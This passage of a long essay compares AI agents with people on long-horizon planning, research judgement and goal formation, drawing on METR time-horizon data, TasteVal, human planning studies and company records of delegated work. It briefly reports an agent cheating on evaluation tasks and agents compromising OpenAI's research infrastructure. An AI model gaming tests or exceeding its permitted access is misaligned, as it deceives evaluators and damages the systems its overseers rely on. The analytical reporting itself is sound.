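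Ord's formula is still a useful approximation. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both a constant-failure-rate curve and a logistic curve to models' results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave roughly similar horizons. The choice of curve matters much more for estimating which tasks an agent can do with 99% reliability. A constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of two minutes for GPT-5, while the logistic curve implies about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

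Each curve compares different tasks, so neither can show directly whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as a single task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) estimates failure rates within tasks and applies its method to METR's records. But its controlled tests used two open models and one family of tasks that didn't involve agents. Extending the result to METR's tasks requires an assumption about how the number of steps relates to human time.

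Ord also found that METR's human experts succeeded less often on longer tasks, but their success rate fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The slower decline could also arise because the human results pool people of different skill. The strongest would supply most of the successes on long tasks even if each person had a constant failure rate. The human results are therefore only weak evidence that people handle long tasks differently from AI agents.

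### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

Few of METR's tasks are long enough to test the best agents. *How to game the METR plot* criticized METR for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of leading models' horizons in 2025. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its model's score by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. The January 2026 revision had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, though Faisal reports that most of their human times are estimates too.

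If every estimate were twice as long as it should be, all the horizons would double and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that affected only the long tasks would be more serious because only newer models can complete them, so it would also change the apparent growth rate.

METR thinks the human times on shorter tasks are probably longer than professionals who know the project would need. But the average counts only people who succeeded, which leaves out those who would have needed longer or never finished.

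Choices in the analysis also affect the results more as models approach the limit of the test. METR's *impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) described a statistical mistake and found that correcting it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The correction had less effect on older models, since the test included many tasks both shorter and longer than their horizons.

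Cheating can make a measurement unusable, as it did with METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Suppose an agent solves 50 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Its success rate is 80% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 71% if the analysis leaves those runs out. None of these is clearly right, since the agent might have solved some of the 30 tasks honestly.

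Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that a tenfold increase in human time always means the same increase in difficulty for AI. They analyzed METR's 228 tasks with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps look the same on METR's chart.

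Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did on all 12 of the measures they used. Most of the improvement was for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn against assuming that the relationship between human time and difficulty will continue beyond METR's old limit of about 30 hours. There could be another flat stretch, where horizons would rise sharply with little real progress, or a steep one, where they would hardly move.

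They also calculated an ability score for each AI system without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost matched METR's published horizons, which gives some support to the complaint in *How to game the METR plot* that horizons may add little to ordinary benchmark accuracy. Horizons are useful for showing that one model is better than another, but their exact values in hours are less trustworthy.

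### Tasks that require judgement

METR's original tasks are unusually tidy. METR rates them on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether mistakes are irreversible and whether the environment changes while the agent works. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task has 3.2 of these factors and no task has more than eight. The 2025 paper found that agents did worse on the messier tasks. METR later found that agents also did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

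The November 2026 update therefore included tasks with no automatic score. Kinniment and colleagues found that models performed strongly where a program can check success, but showed weaker judgement than experts where feedback is slow or unclear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

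An evaluation designer has to decide what is worth measuring, which is part of goal formation. A design can look sensible and still measure something trivial, or have a loophole that a capable model will find. People often discover these flaws only much later, after they have tried to use the results. Designing a good evaluation therefore has both a long horizon and an unclear goal, so this test alone can't separate the two.

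The philosophy test comes closer to separating the effect of task length from that of judgement. A model can read and score an argument in a few minutes, without a long chain of actions that could go wrong. If the same models can finish week-long software projects, length is unlikely to limit them here. But philosophy has no answer key, so the standard presumably comes from expert opinion. A model could score poorly because its judgement is bad or because its tastes differ from the experts'. The first explanation is more likely if the experts agree closely.

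Models are improving at these tasks too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's staff still had no use for the designs, so that bar must be lower than practical usefulness. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* explains why progress of this kind is easy to miss. If a research idea needs a quality of 80 out of 100 to be worth pursuing, three generations of models that produce ideas worth 40, 60 and 75 will all seem equally useless. A further small improvement that takes the ideas past 80 will then look like a sudden leap.

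METR has only a few judgement tasks, so it can't yet fit a reliable trend to them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". OpenAI has reported a similar shortfall on work that its employees delegate to its models. There is fairly good evidence for a gap, but very little about how quickly it is closing.

### Choosing which experiment to run

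One kind of judgement that is easier to measure is "research taste", the ability to pick worthwhile problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the last two of these skills on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model.

Jaffe and Sherburn separated the choice of experiments from the programming. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then plans the next experiment. It can use up to 40 hours on a single graphics processor, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions with the same coding model. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt served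 as the standard.

The main result is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 processor hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

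The quality of final results relative to the experts' improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months. The two figures are compatible because gains usually get smaller as a project goes on. An expert might spend the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, so a model with slightly better ideas can pass the expert's final score many hours earlier. The multiplier measures the experimental time that better choices save, so it can be large even when the final result is not much better.

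TasteVal seems to contradict METR's finding that models have weaker judgement than experts. The main difference is feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the problem in TasteVal, and the Researcher could get a reliable score for each attempt, usually within ten minutes of finishing the experiment. A Researcher with a mediocre idea can therefore quickly find out that it doesn't work and try something else.

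To see how much this helped, they hid the scoring method and the scores on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had done the tasks with the scores available and might have struggled without them too. Still, the multipliers fell by roughly half, as one would expect if clear feedback accounted for a good part of the models' performance.

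Without an official score, both models usually made their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of the task's training data, but scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a substitute for an unclear goal is a modest form of goal formation, and the newer model seems to have been better at it.

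Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI Researchers' solutions. Most of the successful ones combined known methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions didn't contain one either. About 20% were standard methods with adjusted settings, 72% were combinations of known methods, and 8% changed a known method structurally. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for either models or experts to invent much.

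The records showed one clear weakness in Claude Fable 5.1, which was that it rarely repeated an experiment. The strongest human researchers first measured how much a result varied between repeats of the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Without this check, the model was more likely to mistake a chance improvement for a real one. In a project of many months, an early mistake of this kind could misdirect all the later work.

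### What extra hours add

An older comparison suggested that people had a large advantage when they had more time. In 2024, METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, with results from 61 experts who made 71 eight-hour attempts. When agents and experts each had a total of two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored about twice as high as the best agents at 32 hours.

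These results supported the idea that agents start quickly and then run out of useful things to do. People probably spent much of their first two hours getting to know the code, and their improvements came later. But the 32-hour figure is the best result from several separate attempts that add up to 32 hours. The agents' time was also divided into separate attempts, and they did best when these were short. RE-Bench therefore shows that people used a working day better than the agents of 2024 did, but it provides little evidence about projects that last several days.

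Newer agents benefit more from extra time. In TasteVal, GPT-5 improved its chosen solution after the first 30 of the 40 processor hours in 21% of runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 often found one workable solution and then spent the remaining time adjusting its settings.

More thinking during experiments may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep reasoning during an experiment until the experiment finished or it had written at least 200,000 tokens. It often did a simple form of planning, predicting the result and listing the conditions under which it would stop the experiment early. Its multiplier was 38% higher and it cost 53% more, though the interval for the improvement includes zero.

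People increasingly work with AI agents, which makes comparing the two separately less informative. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, a task much like one in RE-Bench. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The task has an unambiguous score, the script's running time, so the result can't show whether the newer model would save as much time on work where people first have to decide what counts as an improvement.

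## Studies of how people plan and choose goals

In laboratory studies, people seldom think more than a few steps ahead. Yet they finish degrees, write operating systems and dig tunnels under the sea, so they must have ways of reaching distant goals without searching many steps ahead.

### How far ahead people look

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues estimated planning depth using a game that is harder than tic-tac-toe but much simpler than chess. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so nobody can memorize them all.

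The researchers wrote a program that gives each position a quick score based on patterns of pieces, follows the most promising line of play first, and drops moves that score badly. It makes humanlike mistakes because its scores contain random noise and it sometimes leaves out a pattern. For each player, they found the settings that best matched the program's choices to that person's. They measured the player's planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the program's search.

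The program correctly predicted 41% of moves that were not in the data used to fit it, far more than chance. It also partly predicted how long people thought and where they looked. When 30 people played computer opponents over five sessions, their estimated planning depth rose from about five moves to about six. Their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, rose by 90 points, enough to win about 63% of games against their earlier selves. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The players did not get better at judging which patterns were valuable.

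These depths probably make people look more far-sighted than they are. They count both players' moves, so a depth of six covers only three of the player's own. The program also plans later moves loosely and often keeps searching after it has settled on a choice. When the researchers made it stop earlier, the estimated depths fell, although they still rose with experience.

People search even less when a game is new to them. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) devised 121 variants of tic-tac-toe with different boards and rules. They had 302 people play 1,808 matches against one another in 40 of these variants and tic-tac-toe itself. A program that looks one step ahead predicted the players' moves better than one that searches about five moves deep. The simpler program evaluates a move only by how much it would help its own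 side and hinder the opponent. Deeper versions predicted moves about as well late in a game, when fewer squares were left.

Estimates of how far ahead top chess players look vary widely. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, cite classic studies in which top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another in which grandmasters averaged 13.8. People also look ahead when making a quick series of movements. According to *The Planning Horizon for Movement Sequences*, they prepare about three or four movements at a time, the next one most fully.

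Eluchans and colleagues also tested whether people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. Players traced a path through a grid on their phones to collect "gems", without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solved some puzzles, but others required thinking up to eight gems ahead. In each group of puzzles, 65 players' first routes best matched a planner that looked exactly as far ahead as those puzzles required. People may therefore plan only a short way ahead in many tasks because that is usually enough. Planning eight gems ahead differs from planning eight chess moves ahead, since the grid has no opponent and a gem can be several steps away.

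### Stopping at a large loss

People also limit their search by ignoring some possibilities, sometimes the wrong ones. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen, and every move won or lost points. They had to plan sequences of two to eight moves, so the longest problems had 256 possible sequences.

Some moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group, and were often followed by a gain of 140. In the group that lost 140, an equally good route always avoided the loss, so volunteers could save effort by not looking past it and still do as well. In the other two groups, not looking past the loss could make them miss a better result. When they reached a large loss, volunteers stopped looking ahead at about the same rate in all three groups.

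Suppose a loss of 70 is followed immediately by a gain of 140, and someone looks past the loss only half the time. On average, they will value the sequence at −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0, although it is worth 70. They may then prefer a route that gains 20.

In a short problem, volunteers in the group whose large loss was 70 took the best three-move route even though it started with that loss. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid them and missed the gain. Huys and colleagues also found that people dislike losses about 1.4 times as much as they like equal gains, but this didn't explain the results.

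Many worthwhile projects require a large sacrifice at the start, such as years of study before a first salary. This experiment suggests that people would often reject such projects if they relied only on their own step-by-step search. But they can also learn what comes after the sacrifice from people who have already done the project.

### Making a long problem smaller

People can reduce the amount of searching by leaving irrelevant details out of their picture of the problem. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied this with mazes that each had seven obstacles. If a person either includes or ignores each one, there are 128 possible pictures of the maze. Ho and colleagues define the value of a picture c as:

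VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan the person can make from the picture, U measures how well that plan works in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the picture. An obstacle is worth including only if the improvement to the plan outweighs the effort of thinking about that obstacle.

After solving 12 mazes, 161 people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and the formula predicted their ratings well. In another set of mazes, some obstacles were important for choosing a route but far from the best route, so people would not notice them just by passing them. The formula still predicted which obstacles people remembered.

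However, comparing 128 pictures to find the best would take far more effort than planning with all seven obstacles. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good picture. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that people build the picture while they plan. In their model, a person starts to imagine what will happen, looks where the imagined events are heading, and adds an object only when it seems likely to matter. The model makes useful predictions while including only a small share of the objects.

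Subgoals can save even more effort. If every step offers three choices, there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten steps. Someone who knows a good halfway point has to consider only 243 sequences for the first five steps and 243 for the last five.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, give the example of walking from work to a post office. If you know the way to a café and the way from there to the post office, going through the café may be a little longer but much easier to plan. The researchers studied the subgoals that 806 people chose in 30 networks of connected points. This trade-off between distance and planning effort fitted the choices better than two competing theories did, but the simple rule of choosing a point that lies on many of the shortest routes between other points fitted them best.

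This rule works without a new search for each journey, because a well-placed café is on the way to many destinations. It does require some knowledge of the map. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, people had to design the subgoals that made long tasks learnable for a language model. Useful subgoals are harder to find in a new field of research, where nobody yet knows which results will lead to many others.

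People also have to decide when to stop thinking. To observe this decision, psychologists hid the rewards on a map and let people click to reveal them, with a three-second wait after each click. People mostly explored the route that looked best so far, and were more likely to stop when it was clearly better than the next best. When the largest gains and losses were at the end of the routes, they often started there and worked backward. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks failed to learn this backward method in the star puzzle.

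Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed over 12 million online chess games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. To measure how valuable thinking was in a position, they used the chess program Stockfish to choose a move after a very short search and again after a search 15 moves deep. Thinking was valuable if the deeper search found a much better move. Players spent more time on positions where thinking was more valuable, and stronger players did so more consistently. A player can't know in advance how much a search will help, so part of chess skill must be estimating which positions are worth more thought.

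### Recognition and search in chess

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. He found that they returned to the same candidate move several times and followed it further each time, which he called progressive deepening. Grandmasters didn't search much deeper than good club players, but they were far better at reconstructing a position from a real game after seeing it for a few seconds.

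Later researchers therefore argued that skill comes mainly from recognition. As Russek and colleagues explain, William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973 that experts remember familiar groups of pieces, called "chunks", along with the moves that usually suit them. An expert who recognises a chunk can think of a good move without searching for it.

Comparing chess games played at different speeds can help separate recognition from search, because fast play leaves time to recognise a position but little time to search. A grandmaster with five seconds per move still plays much better than an amateur, so skill is not only search. Studies reviewed by Russek and colleagues show that both experts and novices tend to make better moves when they have more time, so search helps at both levels.

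In four-in-a-row, however, van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move and found that the players' estimated search depth rose with the time limit but their playing strength didn't. In the program, this happens because players overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of searching further, though it isn't obvious why they would. With only 30 players, the experiment may also have missed a small improvement in strength.

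Another of their experiments suggests that recognition and search support each other. Experienced players were better at remembering the patterns that the program uses to judge positions. Recognising those patterns faster would let them examine more positions per second and so look further ahead. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) place the study in the long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognition or search. Gobet had already argued that larger chunks in memory might make deeper search possible.

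On this view, much of a chess player's foresight comes from practice, and conscious search adds a few moves in the positions that need it. The chess network that chooses its move in a single forward pass is an extreme case of this reliance on practice. However, recognition depends on having met similar situations before. Chess players can get this experience by practising thousands of endgames, but it is harder to get for a task like designing an opera house, which few people do more than once or twice.

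### How well people predict their own work

People are often too optimistic about when they will finish a task, even when they know they usually finish similar tasks late. This is called the planning fallacy. In its best-known study, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked Canadian students when they expected to finish various tasks and then recorded when they did.

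| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| School assignments | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Personal tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School assignments, after stating the deadline | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |

The thesis figures leave out four of the 37 students, who still hadn't finished two semesters later. The researchers also asked the students how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as possible. Their average answer was 48.6 days, which was still too short, and fewer than half finished within the time they had predicted.

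Students who expected to take longer on their theses generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, but nearly all of them underestimated the time they would need.

Buehler and colleagues recorded another group of students thinking aloud while they made their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% about possible problems, and 7% about past experience. In effect, the students imagined one sequence of steps in which everything went right. Even when each step is likely to go well, the whole sequence can be unlikely, as the formula pⁿ shows.

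Students finish assignments all the time and know when they are late, so lack of feedback can't fully explain the mistake. They tended to blame past delays on unusual outside events, such as a computer breaking down in a particular week. Because each delay has its own cause, the student doesn't conclude that something nearly always causes a delay, which is a credit assignment error. The bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the current prediction.

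Other people's estimates can also help. In the last of the five studies, observers made more use of a student's past record than the student did, and overestimated how long the student would take. This matters for METR's time horizons because most of its longest tasks rely on estimated times, which may be too short if the estimators imagine doing the work themselves and too long if they imagine someone else doing it.

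Large organisations make similar mistakes. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Bent Flyvbjerg reports that nine in ten very large projects go over budget. The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France cost 80% more than planned, Boston's Big Dig road tunnels 220% more, and the Sydney Opera House 1,400% more. The record has not improved in 70 years.

According to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business, Flyvbjerg has since collected data on more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields. In a Next Big Idea Club summary of a later book, he and Dan Gardner write that about 48% of big projects finish on budget, 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and only 0.5% also deliver the expected benefits. The share on budget is much higher than the earlier one in ten, perhaps because the newer data cover more kinds of project.

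These figures probably exaggerate how badly people plan. Buehler and colleagues point out that a project's supporters may deliberately make low estimates to get it approved. Overruns could also arise from honest, unbiased estimates. If ten equally expensive projects compete for money, those whose planners happened to guess too low will look cheapest and are more likely to be funded. The student results are therefore better evidence of an error in judgement, although they concern much smaller tasks.

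A project can also be worthwhile even if its forecast was wrong. In an article for the Cato Institute, Flyvbjerg discusses the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that nothing would get built if people knew the real costs and difficulties in advance. But not knowing the costs doesn't reliably lead to good projects. Flyvbjerg quotes an evaluation of the Channel Tunnel that concluded the British economy would have been better off without it. The tunnel was still completed, and trains run through it. Forecasting a long project and completing it are different abilities, and people seem much better at completing.

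One reason is that other people set deadlines. In the second study by Buehler and colleagues, 62 students had assignments with an outside deadline. On average, the work was due in 12.9 days, and the students expected to finish in 5.9 but took 11.0. Only 39% finished by the time they had predicted, but 81% met the deadline, so the deadline apparently helped them finish more than their own plans did.

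Large projects depend even more on such supports. Contracts and accounts record what people agreed years earlier, inspectors check one stage before the next begins, and new staff replace those who leave. The building of the Channel Tunnel is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead any one engineer could think. A comparison between an AI agent and an expert should account for these supports, because experts normally have colleagues and a calendar, and an agent's notes, tests and supervisors serve some of the same purposes.

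### Inventing, choosing and dropping goals

Goal formation is harder to study than planning because there is little left to observe once an experimenter supplies the goal. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to invent single-player games in a richly furnished virtual setting. The games needed a score but could otherwise be about almost anything.

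The researchers then translated each game into a short program that calculates the score from a record of what the player did. Suppose someone invents a game of throwing balls into a bin from behind a bed, with two points for a clean throw and one if the ball bounces first. The program would check where the player stood, whether the ball landed in the bin, and whether it touched the floor on the way. A person who invents such a game creates both a goal and a test for it, which turns an open-ended situation into a bounded task.

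Representing goals as programs also explains how people can invent so many. A few objects, actions and conditions can combine in a huge number of ways, though most combinations would be dull or impossible. The researchers built a model that generated new games. Human judges couldn't tell its games from people's, as long as those games were close to types that people had invented. This restriction matters because the model relied on human examples to identify which kinds of goal were worth having. The researchers had also told people to make a game with a score, which is much easier than deciding how to spend a year.

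Choosing among goals requires some idea of what pursuing each would be like. Collins and colleagues asked 246 people how much fun board games would be, showing them only the rules and an empty board. People preferred games that seemed evenly balanced, rewarded thought, and were neither too short nor too long. A program estimated these qualities by quickly playing each game against itself. Its estimates explained 57% of the variation in average ratings between games, close to the 60% the researchers thought possible given how much people disagreed. People may therefore need to imagine only a few rounds to decide whether a game is worth starting.

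The same study has some evidence on when people abandon a goal. Players offered a draw 142 times during the matches, and their opponents accepted 83 of the offers and refused 59. People were more likely to continue when they had a good chance of winning, but they also tended to play on from somewhat worse positions if the game was fun. Their goals therefore included enjoying the game as well as winning the reward. These matches lasted minutes, though, and refusing a draw is very different from staying with a research project after several years of poor results.

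### Whether evolution gives people a start

People may handle unfamiliar tasks better than networks because evolution prepared them for it. Ngo suggested a limited version of this claim, that evolution selected strongly for staying coherent over time. If this is right, comparing a person's first hour at a task with a network's first hour is misleading, because hundreds of millions of years of selection have already shaped the person's brain.

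The first-time players in the study by Collins and colleagues offer some support. They made sensible moves as soon as they had read the rules, whereas the 2015 Atari network began by pressing buttons at random. But years of learning could explain the players' head start as well as evolution could. They could already read, they understood what winning and taking turns meant, and most had surely played tic-tac-toe. Collins and colleagues describe the games as new examples of a familiar kind.

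Van Opheusden and colleagues found that people who came to their laboratory judged the value of patterns fairly well from the first session, while users of the phone version of the game started out worse and improved with play. The two groups have the same evolutionary history, so the difference must come from something else, such as education, instructions or how seriously they took the game.

The size of the human genome also limits what people can inherit. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify the strength of each one. But they can shape the general layout of the brain, its ways of learning, and drives such as hunger, fear and curiosity.

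Some of that inheritance may harm planning. Huys and colleagues call the habit of stopping at a large loss "Pavlovian", meaning a reflex that persists even when it does harm. They compare it to the behavior of pigeons that keep pecking at a light associated with food, even when pecking stops them from getting any. Avoiding anything that leads to a large loss is probably a good rule for most animals, but it is a poor one for a person deciding whether to invest.

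The claim that networks have no such start is also less true now, because pretraining gives a language model a great deal of knowledge before it begins any particular task, including written advice about planning and many descriptions of what people want. Evolution may still have given people motives that text does not provide, such as the hunger or boredom that leads a child to act before anyone sets a task. Reinforcement learning for a language model, by contrast, starts with a reward that a developer chose. This difference in where goals come from doesn't imply that people are better at reaching them.

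### The same games for people and programs

Collins and colleagues also gave people and programs the same planning problem. Before any games were played, 238 people estimated how likely each of the 121 games was to end in a draw and which player was favoured. The researchers got the same estimates from four programs, none of them a language model, by having each program play the games against itself. The table shows how much of the variation in human estimates each program explained.

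| Program | How it chooses moves | Variation in human estimates explained |
|---|---|---|
| Random Gamer | At random | 47% |
| Intuitive Gamer | Looks one step ahead | 81% |
| Expert Gamer | Searches about five moves deep | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Searches many possible continuations | 60% |

Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method in strong game-playing AI, came closer to perfect play than the Intuitive Gamer but examined almost 10,000 times as many positions. People's estimates were less accurate than a full analysis but reasonable for so little effort. In the 78 games the researchers could analyse fully, human estimates explained 62% of the variation in the correct answers.

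For language models, the closest comparison with people comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. Both people and models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have played them. The score does not measure the thinking between actions. If people play these games as they played the new board games, they imagine only a few possibilities before each move, while a model may write thousands of words of reasoning. Two players with the same score could therefore have done very different amounts of planning.

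## Records of AI agents doing real work

Companies now have records of agents doing work that people needed done. Unlike most tests, these records show which tasks people delegate, how often someone has to step in, and what happens when instructions are incomplete or a customer is dishonest. But people don't delegate tasks at random, so the success rate in these records depends on their choices as well as on the agents.

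### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI published two reports in autumn 2026 on how its research staff use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results of the second. From March to October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

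The kind of work mattered at least as much. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Monitoring a run mostly means watching for familiar warning signs, so much of it may be close to a series of reflex tasks. Code for running a model has to work quickly alongside a lot of other software. The two kinds of task may also have differed in length.

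OpenAI estimated these rates from records of its agents' sessions. According to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. This exclusion probably also removes many open-ended tasks, since those are the hardest to judge.

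According to the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would therefore cut the success rate for those tasks by more than half. Each intervention counts the same, whether it was a one-word answer to a question or a rescue from a hopeless approach.

OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the total, the average would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust their agents more could instead give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

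A success rate also doesn't measure damage, so an agent that finishes its task but harms something else could still count as a success. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

### Who decides what to work on

The September report also sorted the agents' output by type of work. *OpenAI's own data shows AI automates execution, not decisions* (The News International, 2026) lists the daily amounts for early August.

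| Type of work | Agent tokens per researcher per day |
|---|---|
| Research and infrastructure code | 198,200 |
| Technical help and review | 158,800 |
| Launching, monitoring and debugging runs | 133,100 |
| Analysing experiment results | 40,200 |
| Planning research and experiments | 5,100 |
| Deciding what to focus on | 2,300 |
| Computing and staffing decisions | 1,500 |
| Deciding whether to continue or stop | 200 |

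The last three rows make up less than 1% of the listed total. Token counts can't support The News International's conclusion that AI is much better at doing than at deciding, because a decision to stop a project may take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. The table also covers only what researchers asked agents to do, so an agent with excellent judgement would produce the same numbers if nobody consulted it.

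OpenAI's researchers provide better evidence. The company states that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. In interviews for the November report, described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

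OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its own milestones. According to Fortune (2026), the company says it has built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028, it hopes to have an automated researcher that could set its own research questions. The intern already handles some tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, so the two differ mainly in whether they set their own goals.

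Google DeepMind described a similar division of labour in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to the news site Decrypt. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. The 88% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figures, because a change that needed a small correction counts the same as one that a person mostly wrote.

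Weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, though it can also mean AI that builds them alone. Under the article's weaker meaning, people could still be steering most of the work, but Kavukcuoglu's remark sounds more optimistic than the October report.

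### Whether benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts based on METR's time horizons. He estimated the length of real tasks that agents complete successfully 80% of the time and compared it with the length benchmarks would predict for the same models. The benchmark prediction was 33 times his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score, while real work is far messier.

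He also gives a predicted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons for real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the ratios of 33 and 41 use the same estimates, benchmarks would predict horizons of between six and seven hours for the models these companies were using.

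OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table below assumes the two groups of tasks are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and uses a logistic curve, the kind METR uses, that passes through each month's two results.

| Month | Success at 2–4 hours | Success at 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
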